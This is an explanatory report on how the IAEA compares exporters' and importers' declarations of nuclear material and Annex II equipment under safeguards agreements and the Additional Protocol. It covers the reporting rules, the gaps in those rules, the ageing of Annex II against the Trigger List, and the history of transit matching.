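# Reconciling Nuclear Export and Import Declarations with Supplier and Trade Records

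## Why the IAEA compares both sides of a nuclear transfer

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what governments declare about their nuclear activities. Most of these checks, called safeguards, take place at reactors and fuel plants, where inspectors count, weigh and take samples, but one kind can start with records. When a country sells nuclear goods abroad, the IAEA compares the seller's account of the sale with the buyer's, and checks both against customs figures and information from companies and other governments.

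The legal basis for the comparison is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Every party except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which it accepts IAEA verification of all its nuclear material. The model text of these agreements, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), gives the objective as the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". The objective therefore covers material that has left peaceful use for an unknown purpose, even if the IAEA finds no weapon.

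### Correctness, completeness and the second record

Suppose a state declares 400 drums of uranium at a plant. Inspectors can check whether the declaration is correct by weighing the drums and sending samples to a laboratory. But they cannot tell from these checks whether the declaration is complete, because the state may have an undeclared drum elsewhere in the country.

Both questions fall within the IAEA's mandate. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists what the agency tries to detect in a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement: diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Completeness is much harder to verify because inspectors know which buildings to visit for the first two but not for the third.

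If the 401st drum was instead bought from abroad and the seller's government reported the sale, the IAEA has a record of the drum that the buyer did not write and cannot change. Under the model agreement, responsibility for the material passes from exporter to importer at a point the two agree on, and no later than when the cargo arrives. A country that the cargo only passes through does not become responsible for it. Two states must therefore account for the same transfer, and a false report by one can go undetected only if the other reports nothing or gives the same false account.

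A discrepancy is a difference between the two sides' records of a transfer, or a transfer that appears in only one side's records. It is a reason to ask questions, though the explanation is often mundane. Because the method depends on records from both sides, it cannot detect uranium that a state mines and refines at home, which has no foreign seller. It also helps little when the seller is a smuggler whose own government doesn't know about the deal.

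In *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, Mark Goodman of the US State Department and Warren Stern of Brookhaven National Laboratory describe the practice from a supplier government's perspective. They write that cross-checking exports against imports is a basic method for IAEA analysts and has helped them detect anomalies and start investigations, though they name no case. They add that dated transfers help analysts build a timeline of a country's nuclear work, and that such timelines have sometimes contradicted other information the IAEA had received.

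### Three classes of goods

How much the IAEA can compare depends on what crossed the border, because different reporting rules apply to different goods. A gas centrifuge, for example, spins uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The gas is nuclear material, and one rule governs reports on it. The centrifuge's rotor tube is equipment designed for this one purpose, and a separate rule governs reports on such equipment. The flow-forming machine that shaped the tube is a dual-use good, which factories outside the nuclear industry may also use, and no rule obliges a state to report trade in such goods.

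Reporting rules are fullest for **nuclear material**, because both sides report. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state sends the IAEA an inventory change report within 30 days after the end of any month in which material enters or leaves an accounting area. The report gives the date, the batch and, where appropriate, the place of origin and the recipient. Exporting and importing states must also give advance notice of transfers exceeding one "effective kilogram", a unit that weighs material by its usefulness for weapons. One effective kilogram equals a kilogram of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%, or ten tonnes of natural uranium.

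The nuclear-weapon states have no such duty under the treaty, which would have left the IAEA with only the customer's report whenever one of them supplied nuclear material. Goodman and Stern recount that in 1974 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union committed to report their exports of nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states, along with imports of material that had been under safeguards there. France followed in 1984 and China in 1991, and all five later put these commitments into binding agreements with the IAEA.

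A smaller gap remains for states with very little nuclear material. They may conclude a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the procedures and requires only one annual report on imports and exports. The original version also exempts them from inspections. The IAEA's Board of Governors called that version a weakness in 2005, but 15 states still had it at the end of 2024, by the IAEA's count.

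**Specially designed equipment** comes under a different article of the treaty. No party may supply "equipment or material especially designed or prepared" for making or processing weapons-usable material unless safeguards apply in the receiving state. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2022) gives the example of a reactor pressure vessel, which is on the list because its maker built it to hold a reactor core, whereas other metal vessels are not. Exporting countries drew up lists of such items in the 1970s, among them the Trigger List of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of supplier governments. Exporters used these lists to determine when to demand safeguards, but the lists did not require anyone to inform the IAEA of a sale.

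The duty to report equipment exports came only with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement based on a 1997 model text. A state with an Additional Protocol reports its exports of the equipment listed in Annex II every quarter. The importing state usually has a record of the transfer too, but it confirms the transfer only if the IAEA asks, so its record stays in the country until the IAEA has a reason to request it.

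Neither the comprehensive agreement nor the protocol requires states to report transfers of dual-use goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps a separate list of these goods, and its members license their export, but national authorities keep the records of licences and refusals unless a government chooses to share them. For information about a flow-forming machine, for example, the IAEA relies on customs data and voluntary disclosures.

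### Uranium before it is pure enough

Safeguards do not apply to mining and ore processing, and the full accounting procedures begin only when uranium or thorium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Uranium concentrate, the powder that mines ship, is usually not that pure, which might make it attractive to a country with a secret programme. Paragraph 34 of the comprehensive agreement covers the concentrate, as does Article 2.a.(vi) of the Additional Protocol for states that have one.

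| Provision | What the state reports | From what amount |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 34(a) | Exports to non-nuclear-weapon states: quantity, composition, destination | Any amount, except for specifically non-nuclear purposes |
| Paragraph 34(b) | Imports: quantity, composition | Any amount, with the same exception |
| Article 2.a.(vi)(a) | Stocks: quantity, composition, use | Over 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 of thorium at one location; smaller stocks of over 1 tonne each as a national total, if that total exceeds 10 or 20 tonnes |
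| Article 2.a.(vi)(b) | Exports for non-nuclear purposes: quantity, composition, destination | Over 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 of thorium to one state in a year |
| Article 2.a.(vi)(c) | Imports for non-nuclear purposes: quantity, composition, location, use | Over 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 of thorium in a year, from all sources together |

The protocol narrows the largest loophole in paragraph 34, the exception for uranium used in products such as alloys and ceramics. It also requires a state to declare its uranium mines and concentration plants, with their capacity and the national output for the year. The thresholds of ten and twenty tonnes are consistent with the rest of the system, since each equals one effective kilogram.

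The provisions, though, make it hard to match exports with imports. Paragraph 34 requires the exporter to name the destination but does not require the importer to name the origin, and it does not cover exports to nuclear-weapon states. The protocol totals exports separately for each destination but totals imports across all suppliers. If a ceramics industry buys six tonnes of uranium from each of two countries in one year, its government must report twelve tonnes of imports, but neither seller's government has to report anything. The IAEA would then see an import with no matching export, even though everyone had followed the rules.

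### From Iraq to the Additional Protocol

These gaps attracted little attention for a long time because the IAEA concentrated on the material that states had declared. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors visited its declared sites. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered a secret weapons programme there that had relied on equipment and materials from abroad. Foreign suppliers had held some of the evidence that Iraq's declaration was badly incomplete.

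The Nuclear Suppliers Group responded with its list of dual-use goods, while the IAEA's staff wanted reports from states. Goodman and Stern trace the negotiation through the records of the Board of Governors. In February 1992 the staff proposed requiring states to report their nuclear exports and having the IAEA verify the reports. By June they had dropped verification and asked only for universal reporting. The Board would not accept that obligation either, but many of its members were willing to report voluntarily, and in February 1993 it endorsed a voluntary scheme. The scheme covers nuclear material that states do not already have to report, as well as both exports and imports of specified equipment. The Board used the existing Trigger List for the equipment, so it did not have to negotiate a new list.

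A voluntary scheme is poorly suited to finding what someone wants to hide, and participation was low. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, conceded in 1997 that not all states took part. By the time of the IAEA's report for 2022, 35 states and the European Union had signed up, but few of them had submitted anything. Goodman and Stern attribute this to the compulsory reports that had since replaced the scheme, which is plausible for states with a protocol but does not explain the lack of submissions from states without one.

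Those compulsory reports came out of Programme 93+2, a review that the IAEA began in 1993 to improve its ability to verify completeness as well as correctness. The review separated proposed measures that the IAEA could take under existing agreements from those that needed new consent from states. A committee of the Board negotiated the second group in 1996 and 1997, and the Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, on 15 May 1997. In *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States*, Rockwood (2018) quotes the IAEA on the difference the protocol made: the agency had always had the authority to verify completeness under the comprehensive agreement, but its tools had been limited.

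The voluntary scheme had asked states to report equipment imports as well as exports. The protocol made export reports compulsory but required importing states to report only on request, so the IAEA could no longer expect two routine reports on every item.

A protocol binds only the states that choose to conclude one. If a state with a comprehensive agreement does so, it must accept all the measures in the model protocol. At the end of 2024, 137 states had both agreements in force, or 73% of the 188 states without nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the comprehensive agreement, and four had neither. Seven years earlier, 127 states had both. Some states sign a protocol but don't bring it into force for years. Algeria signed in 2018, but the IAEA's *Conclusion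 of Additional Protocols* (2024) lists no date of entry into force for it as of 31 December 2024. The count of 137 excludes the five nuclear-weapon states and India, whose protocols differ considerably from the model, according to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021).

If a supplier has a protocol and sells listed equipment to a country without one, the supplier still reports the sale. The IAEA therefore learns of a purchase that the buyer had no duty to report, but it cannot require the buyer to confirm it.

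### The records and their holders

- **Inventory change reports and advance notices of transfer**: the safeguards authorities of the exporting and the importing state, which send them to the IAEA.
- **Reports on uranium and thorium that have not reached fuel purity**: the same authorities, above the amounts and for the purposes in the table.
- **Equipment export reports under Annex II**: the exporting state, which sends them to the IAEA every quarter; the importing state holds the means to confirm them.
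- **Export licences and refusals**: the licensing authority of the exporting state, which may share them with the IAEA but need not.
- **Customs records**: the customs authorities of both countries. The IAEA draws on the trade statistics and shipment records that are open to the public.
- **Orders, enquiries and invoices**: manufacturers, dealers and buyers, from whom the IAEA receives information only if they or their governments volunteer it.

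## Equipment export reports under Annex II

The exporter's report under the Additional Protocol is the only record of an equipment sale that a government must send the IAEA without being asked. Article 2.a.(ix) of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) sets out this duty, and Annex II lists the goods it covers.

### The exporter's report

Part (a) of the article requires a government to report the identity and quantity of each listed item exported, where in the receiving country it will be used, and its actual or expected export date. The government must submit these reports quarterly, within 60 days of the quarter's end. If a company ships a reactor part on 1 July, its government has until 29 November to report it.

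The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) provide a form for these facts. States don't have to use it, but nearly all those that had reported before 2004 did. The guidelines include sample forms for an invented country, Ruritania. In one entry it sells graphite to a company in Exportania, which is also invented:

| Field on the form | Ruritania's entry |
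|---|---|
| Entry | 2 |
| Reference to another entry | (blank) |
| Annex II paragraph | 2.2 |
| Identity of the item | Nuclear-grade graphite with under 4 parts per million boron equivalent and a density of 1.63 g/cm³, from United Carbon, Inc., Centerville, Ruritania |
| Quantity | 34 tonnes |
| Location of intended use | Western Reactor Products, Carbondale, Exportania (with street address) |
| Export date | 2001-06-01 |
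| Comments | (blank) |

Some reactors use graphite to slow down neutrons, and boron would spoil it by absorbing them. Annex II therefore covers only graphite with less than five parts per million of boron equivalent. The graphite must also have a density above 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre, and the exporter reports it only when sending more than 30 tonnes to one country within 12 months for use in reactors. Ruritania's 34 tonnes meet every condition. A later sample form shows Ruritania sending the same company another 21 tonnes in November. That shipment would be too small to report by itself, but the two total 55 tonnes in under six months, so it goes on the form as well.

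The identity field should contain whatever would help someone recognise the item later, such as its dimensions, material, serial numbers and manufacturer. Another of Ruritania's entries gives the serial numbers of three lasers. The country, declaration number and entry number together make a unique reference, which the IAEA can quote when it writes to the buyer's government. A state that exported nothing still sends in the form, marked "Nothing to declare", because otherwise the IAEA could not tell whether it had no exports or had forgotten to report them.

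Two of the four facts on the form are less certain than they look. The exporter's government usually knows the place of use only from what the buyer told the seller. The date may be an estimate, since the guidelines accept the day the state believes the export took place. A report can therefore describe a delivery that never happened, or one that ended up in another building, even if nobody lied. The form also has no column for trading companies or freight agents between the manufacturer and the user.

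A government has to find out about exports before it can report them. The IAEA (2016), in a guide to reporting practice, suggests that the national safeguards authority contact plant operators that applied for an export licence for a listed item in the past year, and ask the ministries that keep company registers for the names of other companies. Alternatively, a state can write the protocol's requirements into its licensing rules, so that the details on a licence application go directly to the safeguards authority.

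Export reports can include too much or too little. The IAEA's guide describes companies that report items outside Annex II for fear of missing something. Omissions are more serious. According to *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023), which summarises a panel of safeguards specialists, states sometimes leave out parts of larger plants because they don't think they need to declare them. The same can happen when a component goes to a laboratory or pilot project instead of a full-scale plant. A secret programme might make small early purchases of this kind, and there is no import report to reveal the omission.

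### The importer's confirmation

When the IAEA asks an importing state to confirm an export under part (b), the state has 60 days to answer. As the IAEA first published it, part (b) referred to information under part (a), which covers a state's own exports, so read literally, it required the importer to confirm its own sales. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1998), a list of corrections, changed this to information provided "by another State". The corrected wording does not require the other state to have a protocol, so the IAEA can presumably also ask about a sale that the seller's government reported voluntarily.

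In its request, the IAEA gives the importer the name of the exporting state and that state's description of the item, the quantity and the place of use. It asks the importer to confirm them and add the date of arrival. If the goods haven't arrived, the importer writes "not received". In the guidelines' example, Ruritania confirms that 24 individually numbered control rods from a foreign manufacturer reached one of its reactors on 1 November 2001.

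The state's answer has to be specific enough for the IAEA to follow up on site, because a confirmed location becomes open to complementary access, the protocol's term for visits that go beyond routine inspections. Inspectors may look around there, take environmental samples and examine shipping records. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in some other way.

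One weakness of this arrangement is that the importer sees the exporter's figures before it answers. A government with something to hide can copy them back, which it could not do if both sides wrote their accounts separately. Another weakness is the delay. For the part that left on 1 July, the importer's answer might not be due until 28 January, even if the IAEA sent its request on the day the export report arrived.

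Unreported sales are a larger problem. The IAEA can ask a state to confirm only the exports it knows about, and the article gives it no way to ask which centrifuge parts the state bought last year. If the seller's government overlooks a sale, no comparison takes place. The IAEA also has no total of purchases declared by the importing country to compare with the sum of the suppliers' reports.

The IAEA could not easily make up for this by requesting confirmation of every export. Under Article 4 of the protocol, which deals with access, the IAEA "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" what states declare under Article 2. *The Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements and of Additional Protocols* (2009), a paper by IAEA staff for the agency's Board of Governors, repeats this assurance for information under additional protocols in general. A request for each item on each quarterly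 form would look very much like systematic verification.

A duty to report imports would add little where the buyer is hiding the purchase, because the buyer would ignore it. It would be most useful where the buyer is honest and the seller's government is careless. Each time an honest importer reported a purchase that the exporter had left out, the IAEA would learn of a gap in that exporter's records, and could better judge how much to rely on them when the buyer was a country it worried about. The IAEA currently has no regular way to measure how many exports go unreported.

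### The list and its test

Annex II is 42 pages long. Mayhew divides it into seven groups, and the protocol describes many of the items in considerable technical detail.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Reactors and their equipment | Complete reactors, pressure vessels, control rods, coolant pumps; zirconium tubes, if over 500 kg in 12 months |
| 2. Non-nuclear materials for reactors | Graphite; heavy water, if over 200 kg of deuterium atoms to one country in 12 months |
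| 3. Reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium and uranium from used fuel | Machines that chop up fuel rods, tanks that dissolve them, solvent extractors |
| 4. Fuel fabrication plants | Equipment that handles the nuclear material or seals it into its metal casing |
| 5. Enrichment plants | Gas centrifuges and their rotor tubes, laser systems, electromagnetic separators |
| 6. Heavy water plants | Exchange towers and their pumps, ammonia crackers |
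| 7. Uranium conversion plants | Systems that turn uranium from one chemical form into another |

Most entries cover an item only if it meets the treaty's test of being "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work, and an engineer can often tell from the design whether it does. Mayhew gives the example of ammonia converters, which are common in the chemical industry. The version for heavy water production sits on top of an exchange tower, and no other industry needs a converter built that way. Valves are also common, but a valve for a centrifuge plant must work in a vacuum and resist corrosion by uranium hexafluoride, the gas the centrifuges spin.

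The test makes a report clearer evidence of what the buyer plans to do. A country that buys a machine for chopping up used reactor fuel is almost certainly interested in reprocessing, whereas a country that buys a lathe could be making anything. But the test also excludes general-purpose equipment that would serve the same purpose as the listed items. Mayhew notes, for instance, that some advanced reactors run at lower pressure and could conceivably use pumps certified to a lower standard than the one Annex II mentions.

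Whether a graphite export must be reported depends on how the buyer will use it, and a note in Annex II leaves that judgement to the exporting government. If the government accepts that a consignment is for furnaces, it reports nothing, however pure the graphite is. A buyer who lies convincingly to the supplier about the use therefore also keeps the sale out of the IAEA's records, because a government that is misled about the use has no duty to report the export.

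The entries also vary in precision. The introduction to the centrifuge entry gives the rotor's speed and usual diameter. The fuel fabrication entry names no machines and refers only to equipment that touches the nuclear material or seals it in. Mayhew expects this vagueness to cause accidental omissions and suggests naming specific machines, such as those that weld end caps onto fuel pins.

The protocol does not limit Annex II to goods with a single use. The annex's title refers to "specified equipment and non-nuclear material", and according to Sevini and colleagues, the drafters chose this wording so that it would not rule out adding dual-use goods or equipment for making weapons later.

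### Who reports

States with comprehensive safeguards agreements must include the whole article in their protocols, but the five nuclear-weapon states each chose which measures of the model to accept. Their protocols "differ widely from each other in reporting obligations", according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol* (2014). The United States applies both halves of the article in some form. Its handbook for companies, *AP-A through AP-Q various site forms*, has one form for reporting exports and another for confirming imports.

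India, which has nuclear weapons but never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, agreed to report its nuclear exports but not its imports. The draft additional protocol that went to the Board in February 2009 requires quarterly reports on exports of listed equipment, due within the usual 60 days, but omits import confirmation and complementary access. The IAEA may ask India to clarify a report only where this helps safeguards in a country that has accepted them on all its nuclear activities. India's reports therefore help the IAEA check India's customers, while India's own purchases appear only in its suppliers' reports. The protocol entered into force on 25 July 2014, according to the IAEA's *India's Additional Protocol Enters Into Force* (2014).

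Sales between EU countries are a less obvious exception. The *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and other members, which covers the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states, requires a report on each export "out of the Community". On that wording, a German company that sells coolant pumps to a Spanish reactor has not made an export, so the sale never appears on a quarterly form.

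The records the IAEA can expect therefore depend on the pair of countries. In the following table, "protocol" means a protocol with the full text of Article 2.a.(ix).

| Seller | Buyer | Export report | Import confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with a protocol | State with a protocol | Every quarter | If the IAEA asks |
| State with a protocol | State without a protocol, or India | Every quarter | No duty |
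| India | State with a protocol | Every quarter | If the IAEA asks |
| State without a protocol | State with a protocol | Only if the seller's government volunteers it | If the IAEA asks about a report it has received |
| State without a protocol | State without a protocol | Only if the seller's government volunteers it | No duty |
| EU non-nuclear-weapon state | Another such state | None, on the wording of their protocol | No report to confirm |

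The most worrying rows are those where the seller has no protocol. Sevini and colleagues point out that a couple of the states with only a comprehensive agreement had substantial fuel cycle activities in 2023. A country with such an industry can become a supplier, and the IAEA would then learn of its sales only through the voluntary scheme of 1993 or from sources other than governments' reports.

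### How the list has aged

The Board updated the voluntary scheme's equipment list in 1994 and 1996 to keep it in line with the suppliers' Trigger List. The protocol's drafters then made the equipment list Annex II, with contents that matched the Trigger List of October 1995. The Board had not amended Annex II by May 2023, when Sevini and colleagues reported on their panel.

The suppliers meanwhile kept revising their own list, which had reached its fourteenth revision by 2019. Sevini and colleagues list ten items that the Trigger List gained and Annex II lacks:

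| Year | Additions to the Trigger List |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Reactor internals; heat exchangers; neutron detectors; complete systems for upgrading heavy water |
| 2000 | Systems for turning uranium dioxide into uranium tetrachloride |
| 2007 | Special shut-off and control valves |
| 2013 | External thermal shields; neutron measurement systems for process control; solidification or liquefaction stations; ammonia synthesis converters |

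Four of the ten date from the year the Board approved the protocol, so Annex II differed from the Trigger List almost from the beginning. Another four came in 2013, at the end of a three-year review of the list.

The 2000 addition is particularly striking given the protocol's history. Iraq's secret programme used electromagnetic separation, which sorts uranium isotopes with a magnetic field and uses uranium tetrachloride as feedstock. Annex II includes the separators but not the systems that make the feedstock. A supplier could therefore sell feedstock systems for the method that embarrassed the IAEA in 1991 without having to report the sale.

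The neutron measurement systems are just as informative. Operators of reprocessing plants use them to track the fissile material in their tanks and to guard against an accidental chain reaction. Mayhew expects any such plant to have them. Manufacturers generally configure them for each plant, so they are hard to mistake for the neutron detectors that other industries use. A report that a country had bought one would be good evidence that it planned to reprocess.

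Other gaps are smaller than a quick comparison of the two lists suggests. Annex II already covers plutonium conversion, for example, in its group on reprocessing. One entry covers systems that turn plutonium nitrate into oxide, and the next covers systems that turn the oxide into metal. But both refer to "complete systems", so a supplier that ships the components one by one might conclude that it has nothing to declare. Sevini and colleagues describe this kind of omission.

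Annex II has had some weaknesses from the start. It exempts "zero energy reactors", which it defines as those designed to produce no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as enough to make a bomb, and a reactor at the limit would need 80 years to produce that much. Mayhew objects that even a few grams would let scientists practise working with the metal. He also points out that the definition measures only plutonium. A reactor that runs on thorium breeds uranium-233 instead, which is also usable in a weapon, and the entry does not explicitly cover such a reactor, whatever its size. He concedes that a state could hardly import and run any reactor without the IAEA noticing, because other rules require it to declare the facility. The main effect of the exemption is that the IAEA lacks an early, independent record of the sale.

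The minimum quantities are a greater problem for comparing records, because each exporter counts only its own shipments. If two countries each send 29 tonnes of reactor graphite to the same buyer within a year, neither has to report anything, although the buyer now has 58 tonnes. The same is true of zirconium tubes, which hold reactor fuel, when each supplier stays at or below 500 kilograms. Only the buyer's government could see the total, and the protocol does not require that government to report it.

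Annex II also lists only equipment and materials. It leaves out software and technology, such as designs and technical know-how, although the Trigger List already covered technology in 1995. A company that exports a rotor tube therefore has to report it through its government, but does not have to report exporting the drawings for the tube. States with a protocol declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle within their borders, but Sevini and colleagues note that these declarations do not cover collaborations that transfer technology to other countries. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tried to trace such collaborations through scientific publications instead.

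The industry has also changed since Annex II was written. The section on reprocessing concentrates on Purex, which dissolves used fuel in acid, because it was the most common method. Several countries are now developing methods that use electrorefiners, which remove uranium from used fuel electrically. Annex II doesn't mention this equipment. Its entry for coolant pumps cites an American engineering standard that has since changed. The entry also doesn't explicitly mention the circulators that do the same job in gas-cooled reactors, so an exporter who reads it literally could leave them out.

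### Article 16.b and the failed committee

The drafters expected the list to need changes, and Article 16.b provides a short procedure for making them. The Board sets up a working group of experts that any member state may join, and adopts the amendment after receiving the group's advice. The amendment takes effect four months later. Mayhew (2023) explains that the annexes of all protocols then change automatically. Otherwise, every state would have to agree to a new list separately, and the IAEA would soon receive reports based on many different versions.

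The procedure for amending the annexes is unusually strong because it needs no further consent from individual states. By contrast, if the Board adds a substance to the definition of nuclear material, the addition applies under a state's protocol only once that state accepts it. The drafters could have required the same consent for the annexes but did not. An amendment to the annexes can therefore apply soon after the Board adopts it, but a government that opposes the change has a strong reason to block it in the Board.

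The only serious attempt to start a review came in a committee known as Committee 25, which the Board created in 2005 to consider ways of strengthening safeguards. It had a two-year term and met six times. In 2006 the IAEA's staff told the committee that a review of the annexes would be useful and proposed that it recommend a working group under Article 16.b. A second note suggested adding activities and items to the annexes so that they would reflect new technology and give a complete picture of states' nuclear work.

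The committee ended without agreeing on any recommendation. Mayhew writes that governments largely saw it as a political process and not a technical one, and Sevini and colleagues call it the template for how not to carry out a technical review. These critics want the lists updated, but the outcome partly supports their judgement. Because the committee failed on every subject, its failure is poor evidence that governments objected to new Annex II entries in particular. A committee on safeguards in general was a bad place to discuss valves and heat exchangers, because a dispute over any other proposal could block the whole package.

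### Whether to update the list

The most detailed case for an update is Mayhew's 2022 study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research institute. It covers 38 technologies, describing what each one is, its nuclear purpose, who else uses it, and what the IAEA would learn from it. To choose among them, Mayhew distinguished items that prove a process for making nuclear material exists from items that only suggest it, as the IAEA official Richard Hooper had done during the negotiation of the protocol. Beryllium metal only suggests such a process, because other materials can do the same job. Tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the power of advanced weapons, proves that there is nuclear material somewhere, since in practice it comes only from reactors. The negotiators nevertheless left tritium out to reach a consensus.

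Mayhew gave priority to technologies that a known process requires. Nine of his case studies concern Annex II, and many of the resulting proposals would only align it with the Trigger List. He found no new non-nuclear material that urgently needed adding. He did not consider which existing entries the Board might delete, although he accepts that some may no longer be worth reporting.

Sevini and colleagues, whose panel included Mayhew, describe alignment with the Trigger List as "relatively low-hanging fruit". This is convincing in the case of Nuclear Suppliers Group members, whose exporters already need licences for the additional items. Their governments therefore hold the information and would only have to pass it on.

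One objection to an update is that it would reopen a text that was hard to negotiate. Article 16.b reduces this risk because it lets the Board change the two lists but not the duties in the protocol itself. However, many states need domestic rules to make companies report, and where those rules reproduce the list, states must amend them whenever Annex II changes. Sevini and colleagues suggest that fear of this task may explain some of the resistance, though they name no state that has raised it. Four months is also a short time to amend national regulations. The Board could reduce the burden by collecting changes and adopting them together at long intervals.

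States outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group may reasonably worry about the burden of reporting, since they may never have controlled some of these items and would have to find out who makes them. The burden depends on what the Board adds. Ten specialised items with few manufacturers would mean little extra work, and clearer entries might save some work by reducing unnecessary reports. Adding dual-use goods, the panel's other suggestion, would create much more work. Companies far from the nuclear industry would have to report ordinary machine tools and materials, and the IAEA would receive many reports that mean little by Hooper's standard.

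A third argument is that states can already report more than Annex II requires. The IAEA's 2016 guide announced that the next version of its reporting software would accept exports of any equipment, including items outside Annex II, and would let states report on the basis of the suppliers' lists. The abstract of *States' reporting of Annex II exports (AP)* (2015) similarly describes licensing records that governments might volunteer as potentially valuable for the evaluation of a state. Voluntary reporting is a sensible stopgap, and it may be simpler for a government that already keeps its records by the Trigger List. But few states submitted anything under the voluntary scheme, and because reporting was optional, the IAEA cannot conclude that a country sold no heat exchangers just because its form includes none.

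The panel proposes to handle the political difficulty by leaving Article 16.b until near the end. The IAEA's staff would first talk informally with a few countries that have the technology, then include more countries, and finally brief all member states to gauge support. The Board would then set up the formal working group, with technical experts and a clear mandate. This would avoid the conditions that made Committee 25 fail, although states left out of the first talks might feel that the suppliers had settled the matter without them. The panel also saw a more basic obstacle, which is that the staff and the member states would each prefer the other to begin.

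## Matching shipments of nuclear material with receipts

The exporting and importing governments generally both report each transfer of nuclear material, unlike transfers of equipment. The IAEA then pairs every shipment with a receipt from the importing government, a procedure it calls transit matching.

The IAEA's software can pair the two reports on the same cargo for only about 25% of international transfers, according to *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. People have to deal with the rest, and a purchase that a government is hiding would at first look much like a late or garbled report.

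### One shipment, two reports

Suppose an enrichment plant in country A sells uranium to a fuel factory in country B. The cargo is four steel cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, which together contain 6,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4%.

Both governments must give advance notice of the shipment because it exceeds one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, effective kilograms are the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so this shipment comes to 6,000 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 9.6 effective kilograms.

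A company cannot stay under the limit by sending the uranium in small lots, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adds the lots together. Under the NRC's *§ 75.43 Circumstances requiring advance notification*, a company that expects to send several shipments to one non-nuclear-weapon state within 90 days must announce each of them if the total exceeds one effective kilogram. Two lots of 500 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4% come to 0.8 effective kilograms each, or 1.6 in total, so the company would have to announce both.

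The notice lets inspectors see the material before it leaves. In the 1986 article *Transferencias internacionales de materiales nucleares*, Nardi, then head of the IAEA's data processing section, explains that inspectors can check the material's quantity and composition and then seal the containers so that nobody can open them on the way without leaving signs.

The cylinders leave the plant on 12 March. Country A includes them in its inventory change report for March, which is due by 30 April. They arrive on 20 April, so country B's report is due by 30 May. The IAEA may therefore wait 79 days after the shipment for a report of its receipt, even though both governments meet their deadlines.

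Both reports list the material by batch, a quantity that a plant treats as one unit in its accounts, with its own name and a single set of measurements. Code 10, the model reporting format of the IAEA (2017), has fields for the shipper, the receiver and the type of change, such as a foreign shipment or a foreign receipt. States also report the date, the batch name, the number of items, the weight of the uranium and of its fissile isotope, and how the plant determined those weights.

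A single shipment can take up many records. Nardi's figures for 1985 show 20,670 records for fewer than a thousand physical shipments, an average of more than 20 each. If the software counts failures by record, one badly described shipment can produce dozens of failures.

The IAEA holds two accounts of a transfer from different parties, but a national database may not. When an American company imports enriched uranium or plutonium, the NRC's *§ 75.34 Inventory change reports* requires it to fill in both the supplier's and the receiver's parts of the form. When the company exports, it fills in only its own part, and the US tracking system generates the receiver's entry, according to Beacom (2016), in *Nuclear Material Import/Export Licenses*. Both entries in the American database therefore come from the American side. Beacom, who worked on that system, lists the IAEA's matching among the ways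 the NRC monitors whether exporters comply with their licences.

### Software first, then analysts

When a report reaches Vienna, the IAEA loads it into a database and checks that the entries are valid. In Nardi's account, the software then picks out the international shipments and searches for a receipt from the country the exporter named. If the two entries meet its criteria, the software marks the shipment as matched. Analysts check the rest by hand.

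One criterion required both sides to give the batch exactly the same name. The criteria were strict because the IAEA received too many reports for anyone to check the computer's results. If the software accepted loose resemblances, it might pair a shipment with the receipt for a different one, and a missing cargo would drop off the list of open items. Strict criteria make such mistakes rare but leave analysts a lot of work, as Nardi's figures show. Each percentage here is a share of all the records in its row.

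| Year of shipment | Records | Software matches | Hand matches | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 19,600 | 2,995 (15%) | 16,309 (83%) | 296 (2%) |
| 1983 | 20,116 | 2,824 (14%) | 17,116 (85%) | 176 (1%) |
| 1984 | 20,295 | 5,474 (27%) | 14,568 (72%) | 253 (1%) |
| 1985 | 20,670 | 5,416 (26%) | 13,390 (65%) | 1,864 (9%) |
| 1986, to the end of May | 3,533 | 720 (20%) | 943 (27%) | 1,870 (53%) |

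The analysts eventually matched nearly everything. Nardi adds that the open records from before late 1985 involved far less material than a bomb would require. Most of the more recent ones were open because the importer's report had not arrived yet.

*The Application of Expert System Techniques to International Transit Matching* (Costantini, 1990) describes a program that helps analysts find likely pairs in long lists of unrelated transactions. The program replaced the manual system for international transfers in January 1989.

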